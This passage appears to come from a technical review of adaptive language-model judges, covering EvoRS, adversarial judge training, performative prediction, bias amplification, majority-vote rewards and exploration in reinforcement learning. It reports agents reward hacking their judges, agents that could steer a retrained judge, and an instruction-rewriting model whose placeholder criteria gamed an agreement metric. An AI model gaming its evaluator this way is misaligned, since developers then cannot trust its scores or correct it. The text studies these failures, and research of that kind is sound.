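| Criteria added in response to the agent's answers | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Criteria based on comparisons between answers | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |

Training with EvoRS raised the agent's score by 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in roleplay, and it was the only method that made known hacks less common. In writing, it beat the next-best method by only half a point. Two other methods also adapted their criteria but made the agent worse at roleplay, so adaptation alone does not explain EvoRS's results.

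A further experiment gives better evidence that the timing of the changes matters. When the researchers used EvoRS's final scoring system, unchanged, from the start of training, roleplay quality was 60.6, slightly below that of the untrained agent. So the final system suited the agent as it was late in training, and wouldn't have worked as well if someone had written it in advance. A version of EvoRS that could rewrite only the criteria reached 61.2, and one that didn't choose between competing proposals reached 62.5.

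EvoRS gets its new information from the designer's reading of the answers. It doesn't check the designer's diagnosis against human judgments or verified answers, and rescoring old answers only tests whether a proposal meets the program's own criteria for sound scores. The hidden list of hacks is a useful outside check, but it misses any trick that nobody thought to include. The final quality scores come from language models, which can share a weakness with the training judge. These results are good evidence that adaptation can help for the length of a training run, but weaker evidence that the agent's writing improved as much as the scores suggest.

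### Training the judge against the agent

In an adversarial design, the judge learns to tell the agent's answers from reference answers written by people or a stronger model. The agent learns to write answers that the judge mistakes for references, and the two train in alternation. If the agent starts opening every answer with a stock phrase, the judge soon learns to recognize its answers by that phrase and score them lower. Nobody has to identify the trick first, the way Zhao and colleagues did with near-empty answers.

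All the new information comes from the reference answers. The judge is trained to treat everything the agent writes as inferior to them, so its labels become less reliable as the agent improves. If half of the agent's answers are as good as the references, half of the "inferior" labels are false, and the judge can fit those only by learning irrelevant differences, such as length or punctuation. Training the agent against that judge rewards it for imitating the references' style.

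Without references, the agent and the judge adapt only to each other. They may come to share blind spots, and Wang and colleagues argue that this mutual adaptation also teaches the agent to game the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic against their agent, and avoided part of this problem because they did not train the judge. The critic could point out a mistake but could not change the standard the judge used to decide who was right.

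### Good agreement on a small sample

Outside labels are expensive, so developers may tune a judge on only a few. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a language model that rated code quality from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions, and the program kept the version that produced the closest agreement with reference ratings. After tuning on 15 code directories, the judge matched the human rating exactly in 80% of cases, but with the same instructions it matched only 51.9% of the ratings on the full set of 54.

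The full set appears to include the 15 directories used for tuning, so the 51.9% agreement probably overstates how well the judge does on other directories. The judge matched 12 of the original 15 (80%) and 28 of all 54 (51.9%). If it rated the original 15 the same way both times, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

Overfitting may not explain the whole drop, though. Wahi says that engineers rated only 15 directories. The ratings for the other 39 came from a model tuned until its scores were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. If the judge was tuned on those same 15, the other 39 were both new to it and rated by a model instead of engineers, so part of the drop could be disagreement between the two models. Either way, the 80% was a poor guide to how the judge would rate new code.

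Rewording the instructions achieved little. Over five versions, with stricter definitions and special rules for particular defects, the judge matched between 23 and 25 of the 54 ratings. Wahi then changed only the order of the output, so that the judge wrote its reasons before its score, and it matched 28. Repeating an unchanged test usually moved the result by no more than one case, so this gain of five is probably real and the earlier differences probably aren't.

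In an early version of the same system, the model that rewrote the instructions replaced the list of criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, and the program filled each gap with a 3. Human ratings tended to be near the middle of the scale, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program selected the instructions with the placeholder as the best version. The measure used to improve a judge can thus fail in the same way as the judge's scores, and retraining the judge adds a second measure that needs protection.

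### When influence pays

An agent influences its judge when the judge is trained on the agent's answers, but training may or may not reward the agent for that influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) provides terms for this distinction. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own behaviour. An incentive for the shift exists if causing it would improve the learner's measured performance. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the learner to act on it, even with unlimited experience, and revealed if it would.

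In the usual method of training a judged agent, this incentive is hidden. Let $\phi_t$ stand for the judge's weights and instructions in round $t$, and $J_{\phi_t}(y)$ for its score for an answer $y$. The agent's policy $\pi$ trains to raise the first quantity below, and the second equation describes how the judge then changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[J_{\phi_t}(y)\big], \qquad \phi_{t+1} = F(\phi_t,\pi)$$

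The training program treats $\phi_t$ as a constant. It never calculates how a change in the policy would affect $\phi_{t+1}$, so it does not reward an answer for making the next judge give higher scores.

Suppose one answer scores 6 now, while another scores 5 but would lead the retrained judge to add 3 points to every later score. Training favours the answer that scores 6. The extra 3 points would not help the other answer later either, because every answer in each later group would get them, so their advantages would not change.

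An agent trained on single answers therefore gets no credit for later changes in the judge if three conditions hold. Each answer's score must come from a version of the judge not yet trained on that answer. The program must not add later scores to the answer's reward. Nobody may use the retrained judge's scores to choose which agent or training settings to keep.

The last condition is easy to break by accident. Krueger and colleagues tested a similar case with a simple game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

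| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that counts only its immediate reward should defect every time, and ordinary learners almost always did. The researchers then trained many such learners in parallel, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still counted only its immediate reward, but in large populations they often learned to cooperate, because the selection process favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier moves.

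The equivalent for a judged agent would be to start 20 training runs, each with its own adaptive judge, and keep the ones with the highest final scores. This would favour runs in which the agent had improved, but also runs in which its answers had made the judge lenient. Using one independent evaluator to compare the runs would largely avoid favouring the lenient judges, provided the evaluator did not learn from any of the runs.

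Methods other than selection can also reveal the incentive. In three of five runs, a learner that kept a running average of the reward for each move ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time. If its previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the learner usually repeated its last move, so cooperating mostly earned 0 and defecting −0.5. It credited its current move with the effect of the previous one. Comparing answers within a group protects against this mistake, since the same version of the judge scores all eight.

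The researchers also simulated a news recommender. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Any recommender therefore changed its audience and their interests as a side effect, even with ordinary training. Adding selection among 20 recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Once accuracy passed about 60%, recommenders under selection caused more change than equally accurate ones with ordinary training. Selection added an incentive to increase the change.

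One countermeasure is to move the learners between copies of the environment, so that none benefits from the changes it causes. This worked in the simple game, except in some small populations with very frequent selection, where cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It did not work well in the recommender simulation. The equivalent for agents trained with a judge would be to train several agents and rotate their judges after each round. But if all the agents exploit the same weakness, each will receive a judge that another agent has already changed in the same direction.

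A capable agent might steer its judge even when the incentive is hidden. Krueger and colleagues' definitions concern what a learner picks up from rewards, but a model that knows how developers train it could, in principle, work out that its answers will shape the next judge and choose them accordingly. None of the experiments on adaptive judges described here tested for this.

### Influence without credit for it

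An agent can also push the judge in a bad direction without being rewarded for the push itself. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, where a misleading headline gets an immediate click but makes the user trust the recommender less afterwards. A recommender that plans only one step ahead will always choose the clickbait. Planning further ahead removes this problem because the later loss of trust then counts, but it can also make slower kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building a habit.

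For a judged agent, the equivalent is an answer that scores well now but makes a bad training example. Suppose a model judges its own answers and scores confident assurances highly, and developers retrain it on its highest-scoring answers. The agent produces assurances because they score well, and the retrained judge then scores them even higher. Scoring each answer separately does not prevent this, because the same answers that score well immediately also change the judge.

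Carroll and colleagues would call this an incentive for influence, which they define as existing when every optimal policy makes the evaluator develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. The definition applies whether the policy earns its reward through that change or the change is only a side effect. This definition is more useful for predicting how a judge will change, but when choosing a remedy, it helps to know whether training rewards the agent for the change itself. If it does, developers can alter how they select agents or assign rewards. If the change is only a side effect, they have to correct the judge's present errors or the labels it learns from.

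Retraining does not always undo past influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a system has made someone prefer conspiracy theories, that person will still state the same preference when asked again. A judge that labels its own retraining data has the same problem, because its new labels reflect whatever its earlier training made it favour.

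## Why a stable loop can reward the wrong thing

A judge that labels some of its own training data won't necessarily drift forever. Its scores may settle, as the user's attention did in the boredom example, but the judge can still reward the wrong thing, and a developer could easily mistake the stability for a sign that it works well. Three properties need to be kept separate: retraining no longer changes the judge, the judge fits the data its own use produces, and the judge rewards what people want. The mathematical theory of retraining deals with the first two, and what people want enters only through the labels.

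### Stable and optimal models

A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative because they influence what they predict. Let $\theta$ stand for a model's adjustable numbers, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from using the model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ for its loss, or error, on a data point $z$. For an adaptive judge, $z$ is an answer with its label, and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ depends on what the agent writes after training against that judge. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

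$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(z;\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Of all models, the performatively stable model $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ has the lowest average loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. The performatively optimal model $\theta_{\text{PO}}$ has the lowest average loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce.

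Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Replace the coin with a labeller who sees the judge's prediction before approving or rejecting an answer. Left alone, this labeller approves 70% of confident answers and 30% of hesitant ones. Each percentage point by which the prediction departs from 50% shifts the approval rate by another 0.2 points in the same direction. Their formulas then give:

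| Judge | Predicted approval of confident answers | Actual approval | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the labeller's own opinion | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Performatively stable | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Performatively optimal | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal judge is the furthest from the labeller's own opinion, and its predictions don't match the approvals. It still has the lowest error because its exaggerated predictions make the labeller easier to predict. It is optimal only for the chosen loss, and if that loss measures prediction error, a judge can reduce it either by learning what people want or by influencing them.

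### When retraining converges

Retraining converges if the data react weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove this under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards by at least some amount $\gamma$ everywhere and so has one clear minimum. It must be smooth, so that its slope changes by at most $\beta$ times any change in the model or the data. And the data must be $\varepsilon$-sensitive:

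$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta),\mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

Here $W_1$ is the average distance the data would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the current model's distance from it by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the initial distance.

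Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. A particular loop may still settle, but *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed.

The model a loop settles on may also be a poor one. When the loss is strongly convex and depends only mildly on the data, every stable model is close to every optimal one. Strong convexity alone doesn't guarantee this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs cases with a strongly convex loss in which the only stable model has the highest loss of all the candidates, by an arbitrarily large margin, when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would produce.

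### A loop that doubles the right weight

Suppose people would give a confident tone a weight of 1 when they score answers. They see the judge's scores while they work, and half of the judge's previous weight leaks into the new labels on top of their own opinion. If the judge learns the labels exactly, its weight $w$ follows

$$w_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,w_t$$

The weight starts at 1, rises to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and converges to 2. There, the weight in the labels is also $1+0.5\times 2=2$, so the judge fits them perfectly. The judge is performatively stable, and since no judge can have an error below zero, it is also performatively optimal. The weight stays bounded, so the loop is not degenerate in Jiang's sense, but the judge still gives a confident tone twice the weight that people would.

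The result depends on the leak adding to people's opinion. If the judge's own labels instead replaced half of people's labels, the weight would follow $w_{t+1}=0.5+0.5\,w_t$ and settle at 1, the correct value.

Hardt analyses the general case, where people's own weight on a feature is $s$ and a share $c$ of the old weight leaks through. If $c$ is between 0 and 1, the weight settles at $s/(1-c)$. Hardt regards this as fairly good news, because a leak that affects every feature equally multiplies all the weights by the same number and leaves every ranking unchanged. It wouldn't affect an agent trained on advantages either, since the formula divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In Hardt's example, clicks depend 90% on where a platform displays an item and only 10% on the item's quality, yet repeated retraining eventually ranks items by quality. With a leak of 0.9, each round removes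 only a tenth of the remaining error, so removing nine tenths of the initial error takes 22 rounds.

Unequal leaks are a bigger problem. Suppose labellers check whether an answer is correct against a reference, so that the judge can't influence them there, but judge tone by feel:

| Feature | People's weight | Leak | Settled weight | Settled weight with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
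| Confident | 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 |

People prefer a hesitant correct answer to a confident wrong one, by 1.5 to 1, but the settled judge rates the confident wrong answer higher, by 2 to 1.5. Further retraining will not change the judge's ranking.

The last column shows the effect of one of Hardt's remedies, which penalizes the squared size of the scores during training. With a penalty of strength $\delta$, a weight settles at $s/(1+\delta-c)$. The penalty shrinks every weight, but shrinks the leaking ones more. In this example, any $\delta$ above 0.5 restores the right order, and the table uses $\delta = 1$.

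Hardt also shows how to measure the leak from three successive versions of the judge. In the first example, the weight rose by 0.5 and then by 0.25, so the leak is $0.25/0.5=0.5$. Subtracting half of the first weight from the second gives $1.5-0.5\times 1=1$, which is people's own weight. A developer could make this correction after two rounds instead of waiting for the loop to settle. But the correction requires the leak and people's opinions to stay constant, and real training would add noise to each version.

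These corrections recover what Hardt calls the stable signal, the part of the labels that doesn't depend on the model. Hardt's examples are an item's intrinsic quality and a video's quality, but the stable signal also includes any constant mistake the labellers make. If the labellers always overrate long answers, whether they are people or another language model, the corrections leave that error in place.

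Measuring a loop more precisely doesn't fix this either. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model router whose decisions determine which responses it later learns from. They found that ordinary confidence regions can fail to contain the stable router far too often, because errors from earlier rounds carry over, and they derived better ones. In the tone example, a better interval would still be around 2.

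### When a model's labels amplify a bias

Replacing people's labels with the judge's was harmless in the equation above only because the judge copied its training labels exactly. Real training adds errors. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied a growing dataset that gains $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model in every round. If training never moves a model's bias more than $\delta$ away from that of its training data, they prove that

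$$\text{difference from people's bias} \le \frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

The limit is $2\delta$ when people supply half of the new labels and $5\delta$ when they supply a fifth. The reasoning is the same as in the tone example. When people supply half of the labels, half of the accumulated error carries over to the next round, and training adds another $\delta$.

The size of $\delta$ depends on what the model does when it is unsure. Taori and Hashimoto imagine photographs of women who could be either nurses or doctors, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always picks the likelier label calls them all nurses, while one that picks labels at random in proportion to their frequency keeps the share of nurses at two thirds.

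Their experiments mostly follow this pattern. In one, a model labelled the gender of people in photographs of activities for which about 70% of the human labels were female. The first model predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97% when models supplied four fifths of the new labels and to 95% when they supplied half. In another experiment, a small language model completed sentences. When the researchers drew its words at random from the more likely options, the average number of quotation marks rose from 0.4 to 0.6 over 13 rounds. When they searched for the single most probable completion, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeds the formula's limit when $\delta$ is estimated from the first model.

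A developer who tracks only overall accuracy can miss the change. In a third experiment, the model labelled a set of images, half of which showed dogs. The share it labelled as dogs rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points, while its accuracy improved by 1.6 to 2.4 points because the dataset was growing.

This suggests that a judge that labels its own training data should record the probability it gives each verdict, or sample a verdict from those probabilities, rather than always record the most likely one. The theorem doesn't apply directly, because Taori and Hashimoto assume that the inputs stay the same. A photo-tagging program doesn't affect which photographs people take, but an agent changes its answers to suit the judge. Sampling also can't correct a bias that people's labels already contain, only keep it from growing.

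### A majority that is wrong

Majority-vote rewards have the same weakness as the model that calls everyone a nurse, because they treat the most common answer as the right one. Suppose an agent gives three different answers to a maths problem, and each round of training doubles the odds of the most common one:

| Answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
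| Right | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Other wrong answer | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

The odds of the first answer start at $0.40/0.60=0.67$ and double each round, to 1.33, 2.67 and 5.33. This matches the steady rise in log-odds that He and colleagues derived for majority votes. A factor larger than 2 would make the odds rise faster, and they rise the same way whether or not the leading answer is correct. Eventually every attempt agrees with the majority, so retraining no longer changes anything. With few votes per round, chance can put another answer ahead early on, but chance doesn't favor correct answers either.

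*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) points out that, in the extreme case, an agent that answers "0" to every maths problem wins every vote.

In practice, majority voting often helps. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, it raised a small Llama model's accuracy on a maths benchmark from 47.0% to 51.0%, close to the 51.8% that another copy reached when trained on correct answers. The same arithmetic can explain such gains. Suppose an agent faces 100 problems. On 70 of them, the right answer is the agent's most likely answer, with a probability of 0.40. On the other 30, it comes second with 0.35, as in the table. At first, the agent gets 38.5 problems right on average. After enough rounds, it always gets the first 70 right and the other 30 wrong. Average accuracy nearly doubles, but the agent loses the right answers it sometimes gave to those 30 problems, along with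 the variety that might have exposed the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues' own method uses the reasoning as well as the answer. It rewards attempts whose intermediate steps already point towards their final answer, because these are more often correct. It matched or slightly beat majority voting on the same benchmark for each of the three small models they tested. But the reward still depends on the model's own probabilities, so a mistake the model makes consistently can score well.

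### What the self-rewarding guarantees cover

Fu and colleagues present their guarantees as an explanation of why self-rewarding training works. As in their equation for log probabilities, the reward is the model's own confidence in an answer. Let $n$ be the number of samples per round and $T$ the number of rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove that the share of prompts on which the final model gives its top answer a probability of $1-\tau$ or less is at most

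$$\frac{1}{g\,\tau\sqrt{n}}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{p}}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{np})^{(T-1)/2}}\right]$$

The number $\kappa_0$ measures how unsure the model is at the start. It is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of the top answer, so a model that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 answers has a $\kappa_0$ of 1,000. The term containing $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds.

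The proof assumes that the model class contains the ideal solution to the training objective. It also assumes that, on every prompt and in every round, the top answer has a probability of at least $p$ and a log probability at least $g$ higher than the runner-up's. The strength of the penalty for moving away from the current model must also suit the sample size.

These assumptions can all hold even when the judge has a systematic error. They concern the model's own reward and do not link confidence to correctness, so a confident mistake satisfies them better than a hesitant one. If a wrong answer leads by 0.40 to 0.35, the margin $g$ is at most 0.13. If it leads by 0.60 to 0.20, $g$ can be as large as 1.10, which would make the bound about eight times tighter. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the model is most confident in a wrong answer.

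Fu and colleagues accept part of this, writing that the early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". But they also describe the process as a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The theorem doesn't support that, because the initial ranking of the model's answers still decides which one wins.

The result is useful for a model that usually ranks the right answer first but rarely gives it. Fu and colleagues prove that a single round can fail if a model is very unsure, and that repeated rounds overcome this. They also show why confidence matters when a model writes. Suppose it gives the two-word answers AA, AB and BA probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. BA is the best single answer, but a program that picks the most likely word at each step never reaches BA, because it starts with A, which has a total probability of 0.6. This can't happen once BA has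 a probability above one half. Self-rewarding can therefore make a model's best guess easier to retrieve, but this helps only when that guess is right.

### Training loops outside the convergence guarantee

The convergence guarantee of Perdomo and colleagues requires a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover the kind of iterated training from human feedback that Wolf and colleagues tested. Their reward model predicts people's choices from the difference between two scores. Adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction, so the loss is flat in that direction and can't be strongly convex. Neural networks usually violate this condition in more complicated ways too.

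The agent's answers can also be extremely sensitive to the reward model. Wolf and colleagues gave the penalty for moving away from the starting policy a weight of only 0.0001. If training reached the optimum, a difference $\Delta$ in reward between two answers would multiply the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/0.0001}$. For a difference of 0.01 that is $e^{100}$, so a similarly small change in the reward model could reverse the agent's choice. Training for 6,000 steps stops well short of the optimum, but nothing suggests that the agent's response to such changes is weak enough for the theorem to apply.

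The theorem also requires that the same judge always produce the same data. This fails if developers start training each agent from the previous one, because its answers then depend on earlier judges as well as the current one. Starting each agent from the original policy removes the dependence on earlier judges.

Wolf and colleagues' loop had one advantage over the tone example, because the gold model's labels did not depend on the reward model. Hardt shows that a change in the mix of inputs is harmless in this case, provided the model is flexible enough to learn the right score for every input, and provided every kind of input keeps appearing. A reward model a hundredth the size of the gold model may not be flexible enough, and an agent stops writing many kinds of answers as it trains. Both could help explain why some overoptimisation remained after four rounds.

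Stability is possible without such strict conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) studies "no-regret" learning methods, whose average loss over many rounds is almost as low as that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. It proves that if a developer keeps all the models from such a run and picks one at random for each use, this mixture is performatively stable, with an error equal to the average regret per round. This holds however strongly or abruptly the data respond to the models. For ordinary gradient descent on a convex loss, the error after $T$ rounds shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

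An example that Farina and Perdomo take from the 2020 paper shows why a mixture is necessary. Imagine that a judge has a single adjustable number, its score for headings. Whenever the score is above 0.5, the agent fills its answers with headings and weary labellers rate them 0. At 0.5 or below, headings are scarce and labellers rate them 1. No single score is stable. A judge that retrains on the latest labels alone alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If it starts at 1 and retrains on all the labels so far, its scores are

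$$1,\quad 0,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.67,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.6,\quad 0.5,\quad 0.57,\;\ldots$$

The judge's scores approach 0.5, and a random choice among them is almost stable. In this example, 0.5 is even performatively optimal. But the agent keeps switching between too many headings and too few, because the score keeps returning to 0.5 and then rising slightly above it. Every label is also about half a point away from the judge's score. The random choice is stable only in the sense that no single score would have fitted these labels better on average.

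The method has practical limits too. The guarantee applies to the mixture, not to the last judge in the run, which developers would normally keep. The efficient methods Farina and Perdomo discuss need a convex loss and a bounded range of models, so they rule out unlimited drift from the start. Their follow-up, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), reduces the number of models a developer must try to roughly the number of adjustable parameters times a logarithmic factor. That is feasible for a scoring formula with ten weights, but not for a language model with billions.

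Farina and Perdomo make no assumption about where the labels come from, so their result is very general, but it also doesn't distinguish a good standard from a bad one. If labellers overrate confident answers, a no-regret method will learn to reproduce that bias almost as well as the best judge in hindsight.

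## Exploration in recommenders and in judged agents

A recommender learns about an item only by showing it, so one that shows only its current favourites can't correct an estimate that is too low. Suppose a system has shown video A 1,000 times and received 100 clicks, and has shown video B ten times and received none. B is the better video, with a true click rate of 15%, but a video with that rate still has a 20% chance of getting no clicks in ten displays. If the system always picks the video with the higher observed rate, it will never show B again, and its estimate for B will stay at zero. An estimate that is too high gets corrected as the system shows the video and records fewer clicks than it predicted.

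Three standard methods would give B another chance:

- Random exploration reserves a fixed share of displays for videos picked at random. With a share of 5%, B would get about 25 of the next 1,000 displays.
- UCB, which Jiang and colleagues also simulated, adds a bonus that shrinks as displays accumulate. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ displays, A scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 and B scores 0 + 0.32 = 0.32, so the system shows B. If B's true rate were only 5%, its score would drop below A's after about 150 displays, and the system would return to A.
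- Thompson sampling, also in that simulation, draws a plausible click rate for each video and shows the highest. If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, B wins about 31% of the first draws.

UCB and Thompson sampling are less likely than random exploration to show videos already known to be poor. All three methods give up some clicks now for better estimates later, and the later gain is hard to measure.

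### Splitting the videos as well as the users

Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, measured the value of exploration on a short-video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary A/B test, some users get the exploring recommender and the rest get the standard one, but both recommenders draw on the same catalogue. Only the exploring group gets worse recommendations from trying unproven videos. When one of those videos turns out to be good, the standard recommender can use the data on it and show it too. The test therefore understates the value of exploration, because both groups share the benefit.

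To prevent this, Su and colleagues split the videos along with the users. Each group of users could see only its own group of videos, and all of a creator's videos went into the same group. The shares had to match, for instance 5% of users with 5% of videos, because 5% of users exploring the whole catalogue would barely have changed it. The exploring recommender reserved some places for new videos and for older ones with few positive interactions. A video became ineligible for these places once it collected a set number of positive interactions, and only interactions after that point counted as success.

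| Positive interactions after exploration ended | Period | Change in the number of videos |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +54% |

So exploration found future hits as well as videos with modest appeal. The gap between the groups widened over time. Su and colleagues attribute this to creators in the exploring group making more videos that succeeded. But viewing time is limited, so the new hits probably took some attention from established ones. A count of successful videos also doesn't show whether viewers were better off.

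A separate experiment addressed that question by making the catalogue smaller. For four weeks, the platform hid a random share of videos from some users. Each user lost a different set, so no video disappeared entirely, and the ranking model still had as many candidates. The number of satisfied daily users fell roughly in proportion to the share of videos hidden, and the loss grew over the four weeks. Su and colleagues infer that enlarging the catalogue of discoverable videos would help users. That is plausible, but hiding videos at random isn't the reverse of promoting new ones, and they acknowledge that the benefit may level off. A model based on survey answers predicted who was satisfied, so the result also depends on how well its predictions hold up when the catalogue changes.

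A third test bears more directly on what a recommender learns. Su and colleagues trained a separate model on each group's logs instead of pooling them, then ran each model in the same non-exploring system. The model trained on exploratory data produced more predicted satisfaction, and its lead kept growing for three months.

They also built Thompson sampling into the ranking model. If $\phi$ is the model's numerical description of a user and a video, the system draws the video's score from

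$$\mathcal{N}\big(\phi^\top\beta,\; \sigma^2\,\phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\phi\big)$$

Here $\beta$ holds the model's weights, $\sigma^2$ sets the amount of noise, and $\Sigma$ accumulates the descriptions of past displays. The variance is large for combinations unlike those in the logs, so their scores vary more from draw to draw. The method increased the number of videos passing 100 interactions in a week by 5.3%, a much smaller effect on the catalogue than that of reserved places. But the number of satisfied users rose over six weeks even in an ordinary A/B test, so such tests can detect some benefits.

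### A new answer is not a new opinion

When a recommender shows a user an unfamiliar video, it also gets that user's reaction. An agent trained with a language-model judge gets no new human feedback when it tries an unusual answer, because the same judge scores it. Only an anchor, such as a fresh human label, can show whether that score is right.

"Exploration" can therefore mean that the agent writes more kinds of answers, or that developers send uncertain or novel answers to an anchor for fresh labelling.

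### How training reduces variety

Training usually makes an agent's answers less varied, for much the same reason that a greedy recommender stops showing video B. Answers that score well become more likely, so the agent samples the alternatives less often and they have fewer chances to earn a reward. A common measure of variety is entropy, which is high when the agent spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps.

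The loss of variety can spread to problems the agent has never solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems with a reward for correct answers. Problems on which every attempt fails have no direct effect on training, yet the trained models gave fewer different answers to unsolved problems than the original models did in the same number of attempts. Becoming more certain on solved problems had made them more certain on unsolved ones too. The trained models solved problems faster at first, but with equal sampling the original models eventually solved more of the training problems.

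The same thing happens when a learned reward model scores the answers. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way on 10,000 user requests. On a test that samples repeatedly from the same prompt, the number of answers with distinct meanings fell from 5.28 to 2.08. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no measure that grades one answer at a time can detect this drop, because each answer may still be good.

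A common remedy is to add a reward for entropy, but the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a reward of fixed strength isn't enough. This agrees with Hwang and Hwang's calculation, in which the strength needed depends on how far ahead the leading answer is. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) adjusted the strength during training to hold entropy near a target, which helped but required careful tuning.

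### Rewarding variety

Song and colleagues instead adapted the UCB bonus. If the agent has given final answer $a$ to problem $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is

$$b(x,a) = \min\left\{1, \sqrt{\frac{1}{N(x,a)}}\right\}$$

This is practical because even with many attempts, the models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per problem on average. With the bonus, the agents solved more training problems but didn't reliably do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suggest this is because the bonus kept rewarding the agent for returning to answers that had already failed. Repeated showings are informative in a recommender, since a user may click a video on the second showing after ignoring it on the first, but a wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong every time. Subtracting a constant of 0.5 turns the bonus into a penalty after an answer has occurred four times, and this version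 improved test results too.

Li and colleagues' method, Darling, multiplies an answer's reward by the share of other answers in its group that differ from it in meaning. Suppose five of eight answers make the same joke and each earns 0.8. Each differs from three of the other seven, so its final reward is 0.8 × 3/7 = 0.34. A weak joke that appears in only one answer and earns 0.3 differs from all seven others, so its reward stays at 0.3, slightly below 0.34. If Darling added the share to the reward instead, the weak joke would score higher, 1.3 against 1.23.

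| Llama model | Training | Distinct answers | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 5.28 | 31.9% |
| 8B | Reward only | 2.08 | 48.7% |
| 8B | Reward × variety | 5.49 | 55.2% |
| 70B | None | 2.95 | 44.6% |
| 70B | Reward only | 2.31 | 73.3% |
| 70B | Reward × variety | 4.26 | 80.4% |

These results suggest that variety and quality needn't conflict, but both measures have weaknesses. The classifier used in training to decide whether two answers meant the same thing had learned from the same human labels as the one used in the test, so the agent may partly have learned to produce differences that such classifiers detect. The win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, and earlier experiments showed that a model judge can be far from the truth. In one published example, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets, without the reasoning. The original 70B model answers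 "Amazon" all four times. The trained model names three different shops in four answers but adds a long justification every time.

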